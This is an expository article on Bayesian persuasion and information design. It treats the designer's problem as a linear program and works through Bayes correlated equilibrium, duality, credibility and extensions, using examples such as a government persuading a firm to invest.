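# Linear programming formulations of persuasion: Bayes correlated equilibria and their duals

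## What a persuasion problem and a linear program are

Information design is the branch of economic theory that studies how someone who controls what other people know can influence what they do. This designer cannot pay people, threaten them or take options away. A school that gives only coarse grades is a designer, because employers then know less about each graduate than the school does, and so is a regulator who decides how much a bank stress test will reveal. When a single person acts on the information, economists usually call the subject Bayesian persuasion and the person the receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) places persuasion beside two more familiar ways of changing behaviour, altering people's incentives and making an outcome easier for them to achieve.

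Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, contrast information design with mechanism design, the theory of auctions and similar institutions. An information designer chooses what the players know and takes the rules of the game as given, while a mechanism designer does the reverse.

When there are finitely many possible facts and choices, the designer's problem is a linear program. Computers routinely solve linear programs, and each solution comes with a short proof that no better solution exists.

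### The persuasion problem

The state ω is a fact that affects payoffs and that nobody knows at the outset, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Everyone starts with the same prior μ0, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The receiver chooses an action a. The receiver's payoff is then u(a, ω), and the designer's is v(a, ω).

The designer chooses an information structure, which consists of a set of signals and, for each state ω, a probability σ(s | ω) of each signal s. In a medical test, for example, the signals are "positive" and "negative", and the error rates determine the probabilities. The designer need not know the state, just as a doctor can order a test without knowing the diagnosis. A signal also need not be a message. Kamenica recasts in these terms a 2006 model of Lazear's, in which the police have too few officers to watch every mile of a road. The state is whether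 an officer is on a given mile, and the signal is which mile it is. Drivers know the state if officers always watch the same miles, but know only the average chance of being watched if officers pick miles at random each day. When speeding is tempting enough, the police do best with a policy between these two.

Events run in this order:

1. The designer chooses an information structure, and the receiver sees which one.
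2. Chance settles the state according to the prior.
3. The information structure produces a signal, with probabilities that depend on the state.
4. The receiver sees the signal, revises the prior, and acts.

The revision follows Bayes' rule. After signal s, the receiver's probability for state ω is

μ(ω | s) = σ(s | ω) μ0(ω) / Σ_ω′ σ(s | ω′) μ0(ω′),

and the receiver takes the action with the highest expected payoff under these new probabilities. If two actions tie, the receiver takes the one the designer prefers. That convention looks like a favour to the designer, but without it there would often be no best information structure, only a sequence of ever better ones that approach the tie.

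Bayes' rule requires the revised probabilities, averaged over the signals, to equal the prior, so a test that sometimes raises the probability of the good state must sometimes lower it. This is the only limit on the beliefs a designer can induce. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove in *Bayesian Persuasion* that every distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior can be produced by some information structure.

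In their opening example, a prosecutor and a judge both put the chance that a defendant is guilty at 30%. The judge wants the just verdict and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with an investigation that uncovers the whole truth she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation gets a conviction 60% of the time. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it also points to guilt in three out of seven cases of innocence. Incriminating evidence then raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 50%. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she still cannot do better than convict. The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts at 50% and acquits at any lower probability. Evidence that clears a defendant lowers her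 probability from 30% to zero, but the prosecutor loses nothing because she would have acquitted anyway.

### A firm deciding whether to invest

A simpler case, with rounder probabilities, serves as the running example. It is adapted from one that Bergemann and Morris use in *Information Design* (2019), and it has the same structure as the prosecutor's problem. A firm can invest or not. The state is bad or good, with equal probability, and the firm's payoffs are these:

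| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | −1 | 0.55 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

The designer, say a government, wants the firm to invest whatever the state. Its payoff is 1 if the firm invests and 0 if not, so its expected payoff is the probability that the firm invests.

Without further information, the firm does not invest, because its expected payoff from investing would be ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.55 = −0.225. If the firm assigns probability p to the good state, it invests only when 0.55p − (1 − p) ≥ 0, so p must be at least 1/1.55, or about 0.645. Under full disclosure, the firm invests only in the good state, so it invests half the time and earns ½ × 0.55 = 0.275 on average.

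Adding noise to a test does not by itself help the government. Take a test that reports the true state with probability 0.6 in either state. A favourable report raises the firm's belief only to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the firm never invests. With an accuracy of 0.7, a favourable report persuades the firm to invest, but it still arrives only half the time, so investment is no more frequent than under full disclosure. The firm also earns only ½ × (0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3) = 0.0425. No test whose errors are equally likely in both states can make the firm invest more than half the time. A test with unequal error rates can raise the frequency above one half, and the linear program determines by how much.

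### What commitment does

In the timing above, the designer chooses the information structure before the state is known and cannot change, hide or invent a signal afterwards. The model relies heavily on this commitment assumption. Suppose instead that the government could send the firm any message after seeing the state. If one message made investment more likely than another, the government would send that message in both states. Every message in use must therefore lead to the same chance of investment. The firm's beliefs average to one half, so at least one of these messages leaves its belief at one half or lower, where it refuses to invest. Without commitment, then, the firm never invests after any message, and the government gets nothing.

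Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with examples. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the incriminating evidence. A school can publish a grading policy and stick to it. Major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling patients. A drinks company that runs a public taste test cannot conceal the result.

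They also weaken the assumption in three ways. If the designer can't discover the whole truth, one can define the state as the result of the most informative test available. Under an optimal information structure, the designer never wants to investigate further after an early result. And if the designer sees the signal privately and may withhold it but not forge it, the possible outcomes are the same as with full commitment. Intuitively, a receiver who knows which test the designer ran can treat silence as bad news.

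None of this covers a designer who can lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the designer gains at least as much under commitment as in any other communication game between the same two parties. The committed solution is therefore an upper bound on what a lobbyist, say, could achieve, though the bound may be very loose, as in the investment example above. Bergemann and Morris concede in their 2019 survey that commitment "may be problematic in many settings". They also describe a use of the model that avoids this problem because there is no actual designer. To find the largest swings in total output that any pattern of information among firms could produce, an economist can pretend that a designer picks the information to maximize those swings.

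### Linear programs and their duals

The government's problem still looks hard to solve. It may use any number of signals, and changing the probabilities σ can change both how often a signal appears and what the firm does on seeing it. The problem is simpler if the designer recommends actions instead of choosing signals. The designer then chooses the joint probability π(a, ω) that the state is ω and the recommendation is a, subject to the constraint that the receiver is willing to follow each recommendation. Both the designer's payoff and the conditions for compliance are weighted sums of these probabilities.

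Problems of that form are linear programs, which Goemans (2013), in *Linear programming*, describes as optimizing a linear objective under linear equalities and inequalities. In a standard form, one chooses numbers x_1, …, x_n to

maximize Σ_j c_j x_j
subject to Σ_j a_ij x_j ≤ b_i for every i, and x_j ≥ 0 for every j.

The x_j are the variables and each inequality is a constraint. *LP Duality*, a chapter of online course notes, gives a small example that can be read as a workshop's production plan. Two products earn 3 and 5 per unit. The workshop can make at most 4 units of the first and 6 of the second. It has 18 hours of labour, and each unit of the first product takes 3 hours and each unit of the second takes 2. So it maximizes 3x_1 + 5x_2 subject to x_1 ≤ 4, x_2 ≤ 6 and 3x_1 + 2x_2 ≤ 18.

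The plan x_1 = 2, x_2 = 6 satisfies all the limits and earns 36. Multiplying the limit x_2 ≤ 6 by 3 and adding the labour limit gives 3x_1 + 5x_2 ≤ 36. The left side is the workshop's earnings, so no feasible plan earns more than 36. The weights 0, 3 and 1 on the three constraints are therefore enough to prove that the plan is optimal.

The search for the best such weights is itself a linear program, the dual of the original (which then goes by the name of the primal):

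minimize Σ_i b_i y_i
subject to Σ_i a_ij y_i ≥ c_j for every j, and y_i ≥ 0 for every i.

The dual has one weight, or multiplier, y_i for each primal constraint, and one constraint for each primal variable. The multiplier on an equality constraint can have either sign, because an equation still holds when both sides are multiplied by a negative number. Persuasion problems have equality constraints because the probabilities in a recommendation rule must match the prior.

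Weak duality is the statement that any feasible y gives an upper bound on what any feasible x can achieve. The proof is one line:

Σ_j c_j x_j ≤ Σ_j (Σ_i a_ij y_i) x_j = Σ_i y_i (Σ_j a_ij x_j) ≤ Σ_i b_i y_i.

The first inequality holds because y satisfies the dual constraints and no x_j is negative. The last holds because x satisfies the primal constraints and no y_i is negative.

By strong duality, if the primal has a finite optimal value, the dual has the same one, and some x and some y attain it. *Lecture 3* (2026), from a course on convex optimization at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, proves this with Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem on linear inequalities. By the lemma, if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, there are nonnegative weights under which the inequalities add up to a contradiction. In the workshop example, no plan can earn at least 36.1 and stay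 within the three limits, so such weights exist for that system. The weight on the earnings requirement must be positive, since the limits alone can be met. Dividing the other weights by it gives a feasible y whose bound is below 36.1. The same argument works for any number above 36, so the bounds get arbitrarily close to 36, and a further argument shows that some y reaches it.

These conditions always hold in a persuasion problem with finitely many states and actions. A feasible rule exists because the designer can recommend what the receiver would do unaided, and probabilities are bounded. Every optimal recommendation rule therefore has a list of multipliers that proves it is optimal.

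For a feasible pair x and y, the gap between the bound and the achieved value equals

Σ_j x_j (Σ_i a_ij y_i − c_j) + Σ_i y_i (b_i − Σ_j a_ij x_j).

No term here is negative, so the gap is zero only when every term is zero. This condition is called complementary slackness. It means that x and y are both optimal exactly when the dual constraint for each positive variable and the primal constraint for each positive multiplier hold with equality. We can use it to find the multipliers. The workshop makes 2 units of the first product when it could make 4, so y_1 = 0. It makes some of both products, so 3y_3 = 3 and y_2 + 2y_3 = 5, which gives y_3 = 1 and y_2 = 3. In persuasion, the same condition explains why the judge is exactly indifferent when she convicts.

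Economists also call an optimal multiplier a shadow price, the rate at which the optimal value changes as one constraint loosens. Raising the limit on the second product from 6 to 7 increases the best plan's earnings by 3, to 39, which matches y_2 = 3. An extra hour of labour adds 1, and a higher limit on the first product adds nothing. These rates hold only locally. Raising the limit on the second product adds 3 per unit until the limit reaches 9, when that product uses all 18 hours, and raising it further adds nothing. At 9 the optimal value has a kink, and any y_2 from 0 to 3 is part of some optimal dual solution. TTIC's lecture makes the general point that there is no single shadow price at a kink.

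### How persuasion became a linear program

The mathematics of persuasion dates from the 1960s, when Aumann and Maschler, working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied how American negotiating behaviour might reveal facts about the American arsenal. According to Kamenica, they had solved the central optimization problem by 1966, but for decades the solution remained within the theory of repeated games. Roger Myerson's *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982) supplied the idea of a mediator who collects reports and sends each person a recommendation that the person is willing to follow. Myerson's mediator knows only what the players report. Rayo and Segal's *Optimal Information Disclosure* (2010) gave the informational advantage to the sender, who knows how profitable a prospect is to the sender and how relevant it is to the receiver.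 The sender typically does best by pooling profitable but less relevant prospects with relevant but less profitable ones. In 2011 Kamenica and Gentzkow published a general model of one sender and one receiver, in which the sender may choose any information structure. Bergemann and Morris, in papers of 2013 and 2016, combined this line of work with Myerson's by studying a designer who faces many players and can condition recommendations on facts that none of them know. The outcomes such a designer can bring about are the Bayes correlated equilibria.

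## Bayes correlated equilibrium: the outcomes that obedient recommendations can reach

A designer faces n players. Each player i has a finite set of actions A_i and a payoff u_i(a, ω) that depends on the state ω and the action profile a = (a_1, …, a_n). We write a_−i for the actions of everyone except player i. The players share the prior μ0 and, for now, know nothing more. The designer privately recommends one action to each player.

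A recommendation rule π(a, ω) is the joint probability that the state is ω and that the designer recommends the profile a. The designer cannot change how likely the states are, so the rule must satisfy the prior constraint:

Σ_a π(a, ω) = μ0(ω) for every ω.

The players must also be willing to follow. The recommendation a_i gives player i some evidence about the state and about what the others have heard. By Bayes' rule, the player now assigns to the combination (a_−i, ω) the probability

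π(a_i, a_−i, ω) / π_i(a_i),

where π_i(a_i) is the overall probability that player i hears a_i. The player follows the recommendation if, with these probabilities, a_i has at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative a_i′.

This condition does not look linear, because π appears in both the numerator and the denominator. But the denominator is the same for a_i and for a_i′, since a player's beliefs depend on what the player heard and not on what the player then does. Multiplying both sides by it gives the obedience constraint:

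Σ_{a_−i, ω} [u_i(a_i, a_−i, ω) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i, ω)] π(a_i, a_−i, ω) ≥ 0 for every i, a_i and a_i′.

The payoff differences in the square brackets are fixed numbers, so the constraint is linear in π. If the designer never recommends a_i, the constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a recommendation rule that satisfies the prior constraint and every obedience constraint.

There is one prior constraint per state, and player i has |A_i| × (|A_i| − 1) obedience constraints. The set of Bayes correlated equilibria is bounded and defined by finitely many linear constraints, so it is a convex polytope, a generalization of a polygon with flat sides and finitely many corners. Because the set is convex, any average of two Bayes correlated equilibria is another one. The designer can achieve the average by privately tossing a coin to choose between the two rules, since players who would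 obey under either rule will also obey without knowing which was chosen.

In the investment example, let p_B and p_G be the probabilities that the government recommends investing in the bad and the good state. A firm that hears "invest" obeys if 0.55 p_G ≥ p_B. When this holds, a firm that hears "do not invest" also obeys, because it would not invest without further information. The Bayes correlated equilibria therefore form a triangle of pairs (p_B, p_G), with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0.55, 1). The first two corners correspond to no information and full disclosure. At the third, a recommendation to invest leaves the firm exactly indifferent. The government's objective does not affect the triangle. It only determines which corner is best, and solving the linear program finds that corner.

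### Why recommendations are enough

A designer who sends richer signals than recommendations, such as reports, scores or rumours about what others know, cannot reach any further outcomes. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) proved that the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayes Nash equilibrium under some information structure. In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy that assigns actions to signals, and no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

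Start with any information structure σ(s | ω), where s = (s_1, …, s_n) lists the players' signals, and any equilibrium in which player i takes action a_i after signal s_i with probability b_i(a_i | s_i). Record only what people end up doing:

π(a, ω) = μ0(ω) Σ_s σ(s | ω) b_1(a_1 | s_1) ⋯ b_n(a_n | s_n).

Summing over a gives μ0(ω), so the prior constraint holds. For obedience, suppose the player chooses a_i after signal s_i. In equilibrium, a_i does at least as well as a_i′ given s_i. Multiplying through by the denominator in Bayes' rule turns this into an inequality between weighted sums of payoffs. Several signals may lead the player to a_i, and each gives such an inequality. Weighting these inequalities by b_i(a_i | s_i) and adding them gives the obedience constraint for a_i against a_i′.

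Suppose an agency rates the firm's prospects as strong, fair or poor. In the good state the rating is strong with probability 0.4 and fair with probability 0.6. In the bad state it is fair with probability 0.3 and poor with probability 0.7. After "strong" the firm is certain of the good state and invests. After "fair" it puts the chance of the good state at two thirds, just above its threshold of 0.645, and also invests. The advantage of investing over not investing, weighted by how often each rating occurs, is 0.11 for "strong" and 0.015 for "fair". If the agency replaces both ratings with the single word "invest", the firm knows less, but it still invests because it would have done so after either rating. Its weighted advantage is now the sum of the two, 0.125.

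Conversely, any Bayes correlated equilibrium π can be reached by using the recommendations themselves as signals. In state ω, the designer sends the profile a with probability π(a, ω)/μ0(ω), and these probabilities sum to one by the prior constraint. If everyone else obeys, the obedience constraints mean that player i cannot do better than obey. Universal obedience is therefore a Bayes Nash equilibrium, and its outcome is π. Other equilibria may exist, and the theorem assumes that the players settle on the one the designer prefers.

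Economists call this a revelation argument, after the revelation principle of mechanism design, which also underlies Myerson's mediator. It lets us search over a finite list of probabilities instead of every conceivable set of signals. The argument is also useful when there is no designer, because an analyst who knows the payoffs but not what the players know can treat the polytope as the complete set of possible outcomes. In their 2019 survey, Bergemann and Morris also describe the reverse exercise, in which researchers use observed behaviour, such as bids in a series of auctions, to infer which payoffs could have produced it under some information structure.

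### One information structure, or no uncertain state

A Bayes Nash equilibrium is defined for one information structure. When the firm has no information, the only equilibrium is the point (0, 0). When it has a test that is right 70% of the time in either state, the only equilibrium is (0.3, 0.7). The triangle is the set of such points from all information structures, so it is much larger than the prediction of a model that fixes one information structure, and therefore a weaker prediction.

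Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium (1974) is the special case with a single state, so its obedience constraint is the same with ω left out. The designer has no facts to disclose and can only coordinate the players' actions. For example, a traffic light's colour does not change how dangerous a collision is, but a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to see red and stop. With one player there is nobody to coordinate with, so a correlated equilibrium is just a choice among that player's best actions. A designer can therefore persuade a single receiver only when the state is uncertain.

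### Players who already know something

Now let each player i have private information, which game theorists call a type t_i, before the designer acts. The probability of the type profile t in state ω is P(t | ω). Suppose for now that the designer can see the types. The rule becomes π(a | t, ω), the probability of recommending a given the types and the state, and each type of each player must be willing to obey:

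Σ_{a_−i, t_−i, ω} [u_i(a_i, a_−i, ω) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i, ω)] π(a | t, ω) P(t | ω) μ0(ω) ≥ 0.

An uninformed player must find a recommendation worth following on average over everything the player does not know. An informed player must find it worth following at each type, and these constraints add up to the average one, so information can only shrink the set of Bayes correlated equilibria. For games with many players, Bergemann and Morris (2016) define an ordering of information structures, "individual sufficiency", under which more information can likewise only shrink the set.

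Suppose the firm receives a private hint that is correct with probability q in either state. With q = 0.6, the triangle does not change, because a favourable hint that weak would not lead the firm to invest on its own. The hint starts to matter when q passes 1/1.55, or about 0.645, the same threshold as before, because the firm then invests on a favourable hint alone. With q = 0.7, the government can no longer keep the probability of investment in the good state below about 0.15. If it wants the firm to invest for certain in the good state, the highest probability of investment it can achieve in the bad state falls from 0.55 to 0.465. As q approaches 1, the triangle contracts to the single point (0, 1), where the firm invests exactly when the state is good.

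Usually the designer cannot see what the players know and has to ask. Each player reports a type and then receives a recommendation, and the player may lie. So the rule must also satisfy truth-telling constraints. A player whose type is t_i must not gain by reporting some other t_i′, and must not gain by reporting t_i′ and then ignoring the recommendation that follows. The combination is a double deviation, and it can pay even when lying alone and disobeying alone do not. For every t_i, every t_i′ and every function δ_i that assigns to each recommendation the action the player takes instead, the constraint is

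Σ π(a | t_i, t_−i, ω) P(t | ω) μ0(ω) u_i(a, ω) ≥ Σ π(a | t_i′, t_−i, ω) P(t | ω) μ0(ω) u_i(δ_i(a_i), a_−i, ω),

where both sums run over a, t_−i and ω. There are many more constraints than before, but all of them are linear in π.

The government does worse when it has to ask the firm for its hint. Under the rule that gave 0.465 at q = 0.7, a firm with a favourable hint is told to invest in both states. A firm with an unfavourable hint is always told to invest in the good state, and with probability 0.236 in the bad one. The firm with the favourable hint earns 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.085 if it reports honestly. If it claims its hint is unfavourable, it gets more accurate advice and earns 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3 × 0.236, or about 0.314, so it lies. If investment in the good state is to be certain, the government must treat both types alike to get honest reports. The probability of investment in the bad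 state then cannot exceed 0.236, and the government learns nothing useful by asking.

A designer who cannot ask players their types can still send each player a list with one recommendation for each possible type. The player then also learns from the advice meant for other types, which creates further ways to disobey. Bergemann and Morris show in the survey that with one player, two states and two actions, the designer can reach the same outcomes with a list as by asking. This no longer holds when they add a third action, a smaller investment with a better rate of return. A firm with a favourable hint may be willing to invest in full if it hears only its own recommendation, but switch to the small investment if the list also advises the type with an unfavourable hint not to invest. The four sets of outcomes (no private information, types the designer sees, types the designer must elicit,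 and types the designer cannot elicit) are then each strictly smaller than the one before.

### Forges's classification

Long before information design had a name, game theorists had asked how to extend Aumann's concept to players with private information, and had found more than one answer. Forges (1993), in *Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete information*, set out the main candidates. In most of that literature the mediator brings no information to the table. The mediator can pass on or combine what the players know, but recommendations cannot depend on the state in any other way. That is the main difference from a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Three of the five definitions correspond to the three kinds of designer above, without the designer's own knowledge of the state:

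| Concept | A recommendation can depend on | Players must be willing to |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium (Aumann) | chance only, as there is one state | obey |
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | the state and everyone's type | obey |
| Bayesian solution | everyone's type | obey |
| Communication equilibrium | everyone's reported type | report truthfully and obey |
| Strategic form correlated equilibrium | chance only, with one action listed per type | follow the list |

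Every strategic form correlated equilibrium is a communication equilibrium, every communication equilibrium is a Bayesian solution, and every Bayesian solution is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The set of Bayes correlated equilibria can be much larger than the set of Bayesian solutions. If the firm in the investment example has no private hint, a mediator who knows only what the firm knows cannot tell it anything new. The only Bayesian solution is then that the firm never invests, while the Bayes correlated equilibria fill the triangle.

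Forges's other two definitions require recommendations to leave players' beliefs about the state and about one another's types unchanged, and Bergemann and Morris find no natural interpretation of them in terms of a designer. Forges also discussed a sixth concept, the universal Bayesian solution. Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, identify it with the obedient outcomes that economists now call Bayes correlated equilibria. Forges (2006) re-examined some of the definitions in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* because of a mistake in the 1993 paper.

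### Games with several stages

When players move in sequence, a designer can also control what they learn about one another's earlier moves. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends the theorem to this case. A mediator makes recommendations at every point in the game, based on what has happened so far, and players who have always obeyed must be willing to obey again.

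Recommending whole strategies at the start is not enough, as their opening example shows. Player 1 chooses T or B, and then player 2, who cannot see that choice, chooses L or R. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are (2, 2) after T and L, (3, 0) after B and L, and (1, 1) after B and R. Treated as a game with simultaneous moves, it has only one Bayes correlated equilibrium, B and R. A mediator who can react to player 1's move can raise player 1's average payoff from 1 to 5/2. The mediator recommends T or B with equal probability, then recommends L to player 2 if player 1 obeyed and R otherwise. On hearing L, player 2 expects (2 + 0)/2 = 1, the same as from R, and so is willing to obey. Player 1 gets 3 after a recommendation of B. After a recommendation of T, player 1 gets 2 by obeying and only 1 by switching to B, since player 2 would then hear R. No information structure can give player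 1 a higher average, because player 2 can always get 1 by playing R.

Computing such rules takes more than one linear program if obedience must remain optimal at every stage. *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (2026) solves a nested sequence of linear programs, working backwards from the last stage, for the case where the designer and the players have the same information.

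### A designer who can cheat without detection

The equivalence theorem assumes that the designer sends signals with the promised probabilities. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, object that outsiders can rarely check this. Employers can see how many A grades a university awards, but not which students deserved them. They therefore let the designer depart from the promised rule in any way that leaves the overall frequency of each message unchanged, and call a rule credible if no such departure makes the designer better off.

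Lin and Liu give the example of a used-car seller. Of the cars, 30% are good, and a buyer will buy if a car is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller gets 2 for any car sold, 1 for keeping a good car and 0 for keeping a bad one. With commitment, the seller passes every good car and three sevenths of the bad ones, so 60% of cars pass and the buyer buys those. But the seller could instead fail every good car and pass an equal number of additional bad ones in their place. The same share of cars would pass and be sold, but the seller would keep the good ones, raising the average payoff per car from 1.2 to 1.5, and the buyer would get only bad cars. Lin and Liu show that no credible rule leads to a sale in this example, because whenever one message leads to a sale and another does not, the seller gains by swapping a good car that gets the first message with a bad car that gets the second.

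How serious the objection is depends on the designer's payoff. If the seller is replaced by a school that gets 2 for placing a strong student, 1 for placing a weak one and nothing for a student without a job, swapping strong and weak students lowers the designer's payoff, and the best rule with commitment is credible. In general, a rule is credible exactly when no reshuffling of states among the actions that occur under it would raise the designer's total payoff, a condition known as cyclical monotonicity. If the designer's payoff does not depend on the state, every rule is credible. This covers the prosecutor and the government in the investment example, as long as the receiver can observe how often each recommendation occurs. Cyclical monotonicity restricts which pairs of states and actions may occur together, so the average of two credible rules can violate it, and the credible rules need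 not form a polytope.

Observed frequencies do not help a designer who already has private information when choosing how to communicate. *Informed communication equilibrium* (Koessler and Skreta, 2026) studies such a designer, who must also elicit the players' information. The communication equilibrium that would have been best before the designer had private information may then be unachievable.

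### Signals that cost something

The theorem also assumes that the designer can choose any information structure and that players can use it without effort or expense. Neither is generally true. A designer may have limited channel capacity or face privacy rules, and a receiver may have other sources of information.

Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Constrained Information Design*, consider a judge who has time either to listen to the prosecutor or to consult a source of her own. The prosecutor must then offer an investigation at least as useful to her as that source. In the original example, the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge right 70% of the time, no more often than if she always acquitted. Suppose her own source would make her right 80% of the time. The prosecutor can still get all the guilty convicted, but innocent people who are convicted can make up at most 20% of all defendants,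 down from 30%, so the conviction rate falls from 60% to 50%. The requirement is a lower bound on the judge's expected payoff, so it adds one linear inequality to the program.

Other limits are not linear in the recommendation rule. A privacy rule might bound how far signals move beliefs on average. Two signals that lead to the same action may then both be useful, so recommendations alone may not suffice. Doval and Skreta show that with N states and K additional constraints, some optimal information structure produces at most N + K different beliefs. Inequality constraints that do not bind need not be counted in K. The designer can also attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint and, with the right multipliers, solve an unconstrained problem instead.

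If information is costly to acquire, players will not acquire any that they do not use. Denti and Ravid show that an outcome can arise under at least one learning cost that rises with the signal's informativeness exactly when it is a Bayes correlated equilibrium that satisfies a condition they call separation: two recommendations that lead to different beliefs cannot share a best response. The government's favourite corner of the triangle violates separation. There, a firm that hears "invest" is indifferent, so not investing is a best response to both recommendations, and the firm would not acquire the advice if doing so were costly. If the government lowers p_B from 0.55 to 0.54, the firm strictly prefers to invest when it hears "invest", and separation holds. Denti and Ravid prove that, for almost all payoffs, outcomes that satisfy separation come arbitrarily close to every Bayes correlated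 equilibrium.

So an analyst who does not know the learning cost loses little by assuming free information when predicting behaviour, but this is a poor assumption for measuring welfare. In one of their examples, two investors each earn 2 if both fund the better of two projects, 1 if both fund the worse one, and 0 if they choose differently. If information is free, the worst equilibrium gives each investor 0.6. If they have to buy it, the cost can use up the whole gain from having it, and the worst case is 0.5.

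### Receivers who do not maximize expected payoff

Merging signals worked because a receiver who would take an action at two different beliefs would also take it at any average of them. Expected payoffs guarantee this because they are linear in beliefs. *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) shows that, with one receiver, recommendations suffice if and only if the set of beliefs at which each action is optimal is convex. (If the receiver has private information, the same must hold for each plan that assigns an action to every type.) Payoffs need not be linear in beliefs. If one action is worth p² to a receiver who assigns probability p to some state, and the other is worth a constant, each is optimal on an interval of beliefs, so recommendations still suffice. They also suffice for many receivers who do not update by Bayes' rule, provided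 their errors turn an average of beliefs into an average of the distorted beliefs.

A cautious receiver can violate the condition. Suppose the receiver values a gamble by its conditional value at risk, a standard measure in finance that averages the payoff over the worst fraction r of cases. With r = 1/2, the receiver chooses between a safe action worth 0.9 and a risky one that pays 0, 1 or 3, depending on the state. After one signal, the receiver is certain that the risky action pays 1, so its value is 1. After another, the risky action pays 0 with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 2/3, and the worst half of cases again averages 1. The receiver therefore takes the risky action after either signal. If the two signals are equally likely and are merged into one, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 3 become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The worst half of cases then consists of all the zeros and some of the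 ones, and averages 2/3, so the receiver chooses the safe action. A receiver who maximized expected payoff would still take the risky action, whose expected payoff after merging is 1.5.

*Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) repairs the argument. With finitely many states, the score of an action is the largest of several linear functions of the belief, which Chen calls facets. Here, if μ(0) and μ(1) are the probabilities of payoffs 0 and 1, the facets are 0, 1 − 2μ(0) and 3 − 6μ(0) − 4μ(1). Merging the two signals failed because 1 − 2μ(0) is largest after the first and 3 − 6μ(0) − 4μ(1) is largest after the second. Signals that share both an action and its largest facet can always be merged. The designer therefore recommends an action together with a facet, and every comparison the receiver makes is linear again. The result is an exact linear program, somewhat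 larger than the usual one but of manageable size if the facets can be listed. Chen proves that the problem is NP-hard when a compact description defines very many facets without listing them, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case.

The argument is harder to save when the receiver's preferences depend on the information structure itself. Murra-Anton and colleagues extend their test to such receivers. Some pass, including one who judges results against what the information led them to expect, but a receiver who resents manipulation fails. In *Lost in Persuasion* (Eliaz and Eilat, 2025), the receiver is more likely to disregard a signal the less accurate it is, or turns against what the sender wants. Merging two signals that lead to the same action makes the information less accurate, so it can change the receiver's behaviour, and the revelation principle fails.

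## The linear program for one receiver with finitely many actions

With a single receiver there are no other players' actions to keep track of, so the recommendation program is short. The designer chooses the probabilities π(a, ω) to

maximize Σ_{a, ω} v(a, ω) π(a, ω)

subject to

Σ_ω [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] π(a, ω) ≥ 0 for every a and every a′ ≠ a,
Σ_a π(a, ω) = μ0(ω) for every ω,
π(a, ω) ≥ 0 for every a and ω.

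If |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of states, the program has |A||Ω| variables, |A|(|A| − 1) obedience constraints and |Ω| prior constraints. The prior constraints already make the probabilities sum to one, so the program needs no separate constraint for that. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) instead uses the probability of each recommendation given the state as its variables. Multiplying these by the prior gives π(a, ω), so the program is the same.

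### Solving the investment example

The government's program has four variables. Let x_B and x_G be the probabilities that the state is bad or good and the government recommends investing, and let n_B and n_G be the corresponding probabilities for the recommendation not to invest. The government's problem is to

maximize x_B + x_G
subject to 0.55 x_G − x_B ≥ 0,
n_B − 0.55 n_G ≥ 0,
x_B + n_B = ½ and x_G + n_G = ½,

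with no variable negative. The second obedience constraint is redundant, because a firm that would not invest unaided never needs persuading to stay out.

Raising x_G increases the objective and loosens the remaining obedience constraint, so the government sets it to its maximum of ½. The constraint then limits x_B to 0.55 × ½ = 0.275, and the government sets x_B to this limit. The firm invests with probability 0.5 + 0.275 = 0.775, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure. This solution corresponds to a test that passes every good project and 55% of the bad ones.

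The firm earns 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.275 = 0, the same as it would earn with no information, whereas full disclosure would give it 0.275.

The same reasoning solves any problem with two actions in which the designer always wants the same one. Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss a seller who decides what a customer can learn about a product, for example through a test drive. Suppose that the car's value to the customer, net of the price and of the next best option, is 2, −1, −2 or −4, with equal probability. Without further information, the customer does not buy. The seller should recommend buying whenever the value is 2, and also in the cases where the customer loses least, until the expected losses offset the expected gain. The −1 cases offset half of the gain, and half of the −2 cases offset the rest. The customer then buys with probability 0.625, up from 0.25 under full disclosure. The recommendation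 is credible because the seller advises against buying in all other cases.

### The triangle and the designer's objective

With p_B on the horizontal axis and p_G on the vertical axis, the feasible outcomes form a triangle with corners at no information (0, 0), full disclosure (0, 1), and the government's optimum (0.55, 1). On the left side, the firm never invests in the bad state. On the top side, it always invests in the good state. On the slanted side, which joins the origin to the government's optimum, the firm earns zero. Its payoff rises with distance from that side and is highest at full disclosure.

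The government's payoff is ½(p_B + p_G), so lines of equal payoff slope down at 45 degrees. As such a line moves up and to the right, it last touches the triangle at (0.55, 1).

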